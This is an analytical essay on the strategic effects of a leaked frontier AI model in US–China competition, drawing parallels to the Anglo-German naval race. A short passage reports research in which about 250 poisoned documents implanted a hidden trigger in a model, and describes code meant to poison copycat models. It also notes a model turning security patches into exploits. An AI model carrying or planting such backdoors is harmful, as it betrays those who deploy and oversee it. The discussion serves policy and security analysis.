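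The measured lag depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 sets of tests and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to public questions, on purpose or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide to general ability. The scores are also imprecise. In Epoch AI's May data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 158 and Kimi K2.6 about 152, but the margins of error overlapped.

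These lags also grow each day between releases. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December, 29 days later, it was 93 days behind because no better open-weight model had appeared. If a laboratory releases a model every six months, and each is two months behind at release, its lag grows from two months to eight before the next release and averages five. With yearly releases, the lag grows to 14 months and averages eight, even though each new model is still two months behind at release. The best of several competing laboratories will have a shorter lag on average, since their releases come at different times.

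The same arithmetic gives a rough value for a leak. If a rival that is normally seven months behind obtained the leader's newest public model, its lag would drop to zero and then start growing again. The rival would probably have reached that level by itself in about seven months, so the leak would give it those abilities about seven months early. If it took a model that was still three months from release, it would gain ten months. Raschka notes that laboratories may reach a given score with private models before any public model does, so the gap a thief could close may be wider than the published figures. The benefit would last longer if the rival used the copy to speed up its own research. Leading companies already use their models this way, and Epoch AI expects this to widen their lead.

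### Who has the computers

The gap in computing power is larger than the gap in months suggests. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.AI combined, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI's advantage was even greater. These figures compare individual companies, and China also has much larger ones, such as Alibaba. A government that obtained a stolen model could combine the computers of several firms to run it.

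Epoch AI's estimates of the arithmetic operations used to train particular models also differ widely:

| Model | Released | Training operations (trillion trillion) | Epoch AI's capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI, American) | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, American) | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (Chinese) | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, Chinese) | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |

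Epoch AI labels the computing estimates for both American models, GPT-5 and Grok 4, speculative. If they are roughly right, Moonshot came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later with about an eleventh of the computing. Some of that saving came from better methods, which the leaders can use too, and some may have come from distillation. Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size. So a follower can get close to last year's best model with relatively little computing, but to overtake the leaders it would have to improve its efficiency faster than they do, and they can run more experiments.

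In April Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because of American export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production. Chinese companies could get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting computing power. In July a White House official said that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3, but Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan 2026, *White House*). On 19 November the US Commerce Department began requiring licences that restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. The Business Times' sources say that if Moonshot lost that access completely, the time between its major releases could grow from the usual six months to a year or more.

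A rival that stole a model would still be short of chips. The number of copies a country can run at once depends on how many chips it has, what share of them it sets aside for running models, and how many chips each copy needs. Suppose a rival has a tenth of the leader's chips, of equal quality. If both use a fifth of their chips to run the same model, the rival can run a tenth as many copies. If the rival raises its share to three-fifths, it can run 30 per cent as many, but it has half as many chips left for training and experiments, which would slow its work on the next model.

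Some tasks need very little computing power. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that Z.AI's GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. A state could carry out many such attacks with far fewer chips than the leading laboratories have. It would need many more chips to offer the model to a whole economy or to run thousands of copies on AI research.

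## 2025–2026: The naval case applied to leaked AI capability

Few writers have compared AI directly with the Anglo-German naval race. Prasad and Welch do so in *AI Race* to argue that the United States must stay ahead of China. They distinguish definite races, which end when someone reaches a finish line, from indefinite ones, in which either side can gain or lose ground at any time. They use Britain and Germany as their historical example of an indefinite race, because each could later reverse any advantage the other won. They say Germany had four dreadnoughts in 1908 and Britain had two, but those are the numbers each country ordered for 1908–9. At the end of 1908 Britain had four in service and Germany had none. The mistake makes Britain look weaker than it was, but it doesn't affect the distinction between the two kinds of race.

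Bellin (2023), in *Lessons from the Anglo-German Arms Race for the United States Navy*, compares the two fleets with those of the United States and China today. American Affairs' *Analogy and Strategy* compares the whole American rivalry with China to the Edwardian period. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* treats nuclear weapons and the space race as the clearest precedents for AI. None of these works discusses a stolen AI model, so the claims about leaks below are inferred from the naval record and the AI figures, except where they are attributed to a named writer.

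James Lewis thinks such comparisons are a mistake. In CEPA's *AI and Arms Races*, he argues that AI is a software tool, that companies build it for profit, and that earlier races had a simple measure of success because anyone could count battleships. Battleship counts were less reliable than he suggests. The Admiralty could see German shipyards and still forecast 13 to 21 German dreadnoughts for a date when Germany had ten. But Lewis is right that there is no agreed unit for measuring AI.

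LSE's *Are Sino-US relations really comparable to the WWI-era Anglo-German rivalry?* criticizes the history that analysts use. Their footnotes usually trace back through Paul Kennedy to Arthur Marder. Later historians have disputed Marder's account of *Dreadnought* as a weapon against Germany. Analysts who rely on Marder may assume that each advance responds to the rival country. But Fisher had other reasons for building *Dreadnought*, and an AI company may release a model mainly to beat a domestic competitor.

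### Six points of comparison

| | The naval race | A leaked AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of closing | Almost three years to the first German dreadnought; 62 per cent of the British number by July 1914 | Hours or weeks to copy the file, but chips limit its use |
| Visibility to the rival | Attachés saw the yards but misjudged delivery dates | The victim may not know about the theft |
| Can the leader outbuild? | Yes, for less than 1 per cent of national income | Yes in chips, but a thief may take the next model too |
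| Vital to both sides? | Vital to Britain, less so to Germany | Disputed for both |
| Spread to third parties | Slow and expensive | Almost free if someone publishes the file |
| Does it speed its own improvement? | No | Increasingly |

At one gigabit per second, a six-terabyte model file takes about 13 hours to copy. A thief who sent it out at a hundredth of that speed to avoid notice would need eight weeks. Both are much shorter than the time Germany needed to build *Nassau*. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, says that a government could field a new military capability within weeks. This is plausible for hacking, but for drones, as Bauschard (2026) points out in *The Race to What?*, someone still has to find the minerals, build the factories and train the units.

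A secret theft would leave the two sides with different ideas of their relative strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that AI is hard to count and that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised it. In the earlier example, two sides quarrel over something worth 100, and war costs each of them 5. If both give the leader a 90 per cent chance of winning, they expect 85 and 5 from war, so they can find a settlement. If the rival then secretly steals a model that cuts the leader's chance to 70 per cent, the leader still expects 85 but the rival now expects 25, and no division of 100 satisfies both. If the leader knew about the theft, it would expect 65, and a settlement would again be possible. The rival could reveal what it has, but the leader would then look for the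 leak, and the rival might lose its access to the next model.

Theft can also correct a government's mistaken belief about a rival's capability. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, testified to a congressional commission that Anthropic had not offered its Mythos model for general use, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do (Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). A government that cannot examine a rival's best model may overestimate it, as the Admiralty overestimated German building speed.

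The two cases look most alike in the leader's ability to outbuild its rival. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts American computing power at ten times China's and estimates that this gives America a lead of one to two years. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that the Chinese firm Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. But most estimates put Chinese models well under a year behind, so their developers have done better than the chip figures alone would suggest. Outbuilding also worked for Britain partly because Germany could not take the new British ships, whereas an AI developer that trains a better model without improving its security may end up giving its rival the same capability.

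How vital AI is to each side depends on what people expect from it. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips was the most important controllable factor in whether China closed the gap. Lohn thinks the two countries are running different races, with American companies seeking the most capable system at any cost and China trying to get its cheap, good-enough models to as many users as possible. He points out that China blocks American AI services and by April had bought none of the American chips Washington had recently allowed it to buy. Anthropic replies that Chinese military strategists see AI as a way to catch up with the American armed forces and then surpass them. If both governments came to believe that AI would decide a war, the closer parallel would be the land race of 1912–14, in which Germany and Russia each depended on its army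 for survival.

Other countries acquired dreadnoughts, but they had to build them or order them from foreign yards, and Britain was able to seize the two Ottoman ships before delivery. No government can seize every copy of a leaked model that thousands of people have downloaded. A state that stole a model would have reason to keep it to itself, because its advantage would shrink with every copy others obtained. The danger of the model spreading is greater if the state is careless or passes it to a company that publishes it.

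The last difference is that a stolen AI model can help the thief develop better models, whereas a dreadnought could not help design the next dreadnought. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

### The finished product and the skill behind it

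Gilli and Gilli's argument that stolen plans are of little use without experience applies only partly to leaked AI capability. A model file is a finished product, so someone who steals one only to use it needs almost none of that experience.

Stealing a model's weights does much less for someone who wants to make the next model. Lohn gives the example of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Building one is hard even with stolen designs, and keeping it running takes tacit knowledge that teams of engineers have built up over decades. A laboratory that steals weights is in a similar position when it starts to train a successor.

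There are three reasons to think the limit is weaker for AI than for aircraft. The first is that Chinese laboratories already have much of the necessary skill. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Chinese AI scientists are "genuinely innovative" and that several other factors explain their progress at least as well as distillation does. These laboratories therefore come closer to meeting Gilli and Gilli's first condition, an industry able to use foreign knowledge, than Chinese aircraft makers did in the 1990s.

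Tacit knowledge is also becoming easier to steal. Lohn observes that companies are writing down their working methods so that AI agents can use them. An engineer who explains a fault to an agent, or lets it record the repair, leaves a file that a hacker can copy. A complete set of these records might contain much more than one defector could take, though nobody has shown how much of an organisation's skill they capture.

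The stolen model can also help with the research, as Amodei's account implies. It is uncertain how far this would make up for the thief's lack of experience, and it would depend on whether the thief had enough chips to test the model's suggestions.

A thief would also have to trust that the stolen model had not been sabotaged. Lohn cites research in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger, an input that changes a model's behaviour. He also says that leaked Anthropic code contained a routine meant to poison models built to copy the company's product. A navy could inspect a captured ship by taking it apart, but engineers have no reliable way to find every trigger in a large set of weights. A government might therefore use a suspect model to search for software flaws, where people can check each result, but hesitate to connect it to its own command systems.

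### How long a lead takes to return

A simple calculation shows why the thief's own skill matters so much. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead and a leak reduces the lead to zero. The leader then makes one month of progress every month, and the thief makes *r* months of progress, where *r* is less than 1. The lead grows by 1 − *r* each month, so it returns to its old size after *L*/(1 − *r*) months. Lohn says Chinese models have tended to be about half a year behind, so take *L* as 6:

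| Thief's pace (*r*) | Months until a six-month lead returns |
|---|---|
| 0 (no progress of its own) | 6 |
| 0.5 | 12 |
| 0.75 | 24 |
| 0.9 | 60 |
| 1 | Never |

The example assumes that the thief gets the leader's newest model, released or not, and can use it at once. It also assumes that both sides move at steady speeds, that the leak does not change the leader's plans, and that there is only one leak. If the thief stole the current model every six months and had an *r* of 0.5, it would never be more than three months behind.

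*r* is hard to choose because a follower's speed may depend on being behind. A follower that stays six months behind is moving as fast as the leader, which suggests an *r* of 1 and a lead that never returns. But it can train on the leader's answers and read about methods that already work, and it would lose both kinds of help once it caught up.

Suppose instead that the thief advances at half the leader's pace when the two are level and speeds up steadily as it falls behind, until it matches the leader's pace at a lag of six months. The gap of *g* months then grows by ½ − *g*/12 a month, and after *t* months it is 6(1 − e^(−*t*/12)). The leader recovers half its old six-month lead in a little over eight months. It is 3.8 months ahead after one year and 5.2 after two, and the last part of the lead takes a long time to return.

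A leader that slows down for safety takes even longer to regain its lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls for legal speed limits on AI that improves itself. If such limits cut the leader to three-quarters of its original pace while the thief continued at half that pace, the leader would need 24 months instead of 12 to regain its six-month lead. If the leader slowed to half its original pace, the two would stay level.

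### Threatening sabotage

The best-known proposal for keeping the peace during an AI race comes from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They argue that states will deter one another from seeking sole control of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. If one state made an aggressive bid for it, its rivals would sabotage the project by hacking it or, in the last resort, attacking its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Their strategy also includes competition and efforts to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. They fear, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

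This deterrent works only if the weaker side expects the stronger side's success to be terrible for it. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* includes the premise that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States developed superintelligence alone. It also notes that the argument treats each country as a single decision-maker, which fits China better than the United States, where private companies make many of the key decisions. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They allow that either might take the risk if it could see the other's AI improving itself very rapidly.

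*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls the proposal compelling but prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. Fisher's threats against the German fleet give this reply some support. They may have made Germany more cautious, but they also strengthened the case there for building more ships. A government that expects sabotage may likewise hide its data centres and speed up its AI development.

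In this scheme, sabotage is meant to stop a leader from pulling away, so a rival that has just stolen the leader's model has less reason to attempt it. The leader might now want to sabotage the thief, but it could not be sure of destroying every copy of the model, so it would have to attack the chips that run the copies. The chips are easier to find, but an attack on them would be harder to deny and would look more like the start of a war.

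### Preventive war after a leak

RAND, an American research organisation, has studied whether AI could lead to preventive war. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the conditions that would push a state towards attack and apply them to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can at least match human abilities. Another version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, compares three scenarios and judges the probability of war to be low. It finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's.

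This finding applies to leaks because theft can end a monopoly. A leader might attack to prevent a theft, but only if it knew about the plan, and better security would cost much less than a war. After the theft, it is too late to preserve the monopoly. The danger zone that Tirpitz feared lasted for years because everyone could watch the German fleet grow. A thief who secretly copies an AI capability gets through much of that zone before the leader notices.

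The more worrying period may come afterwards, when the thief, rather than the leader, may have a reason to hurry. If the leader has more chips and better researchers, it can expect to regain its lead by waiting. In the example above, the thief's position is strongest on the first day, and it loses that advantage over the next 12 to 24 months. Moltke saw Germany's position on land in 1914 in much the same way, expecting its advantage to be gone by 1917.

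Prasad and Welch describe a similar danger that could arise without a leak. If Chinese leaders saw that they had drawn level but did not expect it to last, they might think it was the time to move against Taiwan. Nick Mulder, a historian they quote, calls this feeling "temporal claustrophobia".

A leak would create such a window only if the thief believed that its equality with the leader was temporary. The thief would also have to give AI more weight than the ships, missiles and allies involved in a war over Taiwan, most of which the theft would not change. And it would have to turn the model into military strength before the leader regained its lead. That would be easiest with cyberattacks, which need little equipment, but a cyber advantage alone would be a poor reason to risk an invasion.

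Nuclear weapons make the window even less tempting. In an essay in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to neutralise a nuclear arsenal. Rendall and colleagues reply to Fearon that governments might act on the fear of a disarming strike even if the fear were unfounded.

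They also cite writers who think espionage would make any AI advantage short-lived. If leaders believed that, they would have less reason to fight over who comes first, and frequent leaks might even ease tensions. But leaks would also leave more people with dangerous models, which is a serious drawback. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend preparing to withstand whatever advanced AI brings, whoever builds it first. That would include a successful theft. For example, better-protected computer networks would limit what a thief could do with a stolen model, without anyone having to attack the thief.

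### The argument for a longer lead

Anthropic argued for widening the gap in a May 2026 paper, saying that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028. In a close race, it argued, companies would release models sooner and test them less, and governments would hesitate to regulate them for fear of falling behind. Amodei told ChinaTalk that it would be rational for both sides to keep pushing the technology forward unless there was very strong evidence of danger.

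Amodei's September essay added a proposal to slow down. Companies would admit outside evaluators, coordinate their pace within democratic countries, and then try to reach an agreement with China. In Bauschard's summary, democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead. A leak therefore threatens Amodei's plan in particular. A developer with a six-month lead could spend those months on safety tests, but if someone stole its model on the first day, it would have to give up the tests or risk falling behind.

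A longer lead also gives a thief more to gain. With an *r* of 0.5, a lost 18-month lead takes three years to regain. Lohn advises Congress to demand assurances that AI developers can protect their technology before Congress helps them with energy, finance or regulation. By this arithmetic, his advice becomes more important as Anthropic's policy succeeds in lengthening the lead.

Amodei's critics disagree with him for different reasons. Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop, but asks what the lead is in, how large it is and how long it would last. He thinks an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window", and cites a 2025 analysis warning that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work before the advantage became permanent. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) objects instead to the slowdown.

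The naval record partly supports Bauschard's warning. When Britain widened its margin after 1909, Germany argued for a while and then shifted its money to the army rather than attack. German generals did want war when they expected Russia's army to outgrow their own, but that army could have invaded Germany, which a stronger British fleet could not have done. A large American lead in AI would be more dangerous if China expected it to threaten China's survival than if China expected only to lose some markets and influence.

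In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether AI companies should set the pace at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling President Trump that America must win "the AI War". Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's judgement that the story of China racing towards superintelligence comes almost entirely from people associated with the United States. They worry that repeating this story could push China into such a race.

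Arms makers also helped spread the naval scare of 1909. The Admiralty was right to check their claims, but many of them were true. The AI companies' commercial interest is likewise a reason to check their claims about China, but it does not determine whether they are correct.

### A single weapon or a general technology

All these arguments treat a lead in AI as much like a lead in battleships. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose work Prasad and Welch discuss, thinks great powers gain more from spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies than from having a lead in them. Ding and Allan Dafoe have compared AI with electricity, which changed warfare gradually and through many different uses. On this view, the important gap is in how well two countries use AI, so stealing the best model gains a country rather little.

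Other writers divide the competition in similar ways. RAND (2026) describes a "pentathlon" of five races, including developing AGI, using AI for military power and adopting it throughout the economy. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* rejects the idea of a single finish line or winner. Even Anthropic, which considers model capability the most important front, accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster.

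Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) adds that leading armed forces often struggle with innovations that disrupt their organisation, because it is hard to argue for change in a service that believes it is ahead. A challenger with a stolen model might therefore reorganise faster than the country that developed it. The Royal Navy was a partial exception, since Fisher forced through a new type of battleship while Britain was well ahead.

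The comparison with electricity fits hacking less well. Countries took decades to electrify their factories, but an intelligence service could use a stolen model against a rival's software within a week of obtaining it. The first effects of a leak would therefore probably appear in espionage and cyberattacks. Industrial gains would come later, and if a country were short of chips, newer models might surpass the stolen one before most of its factories had used it.
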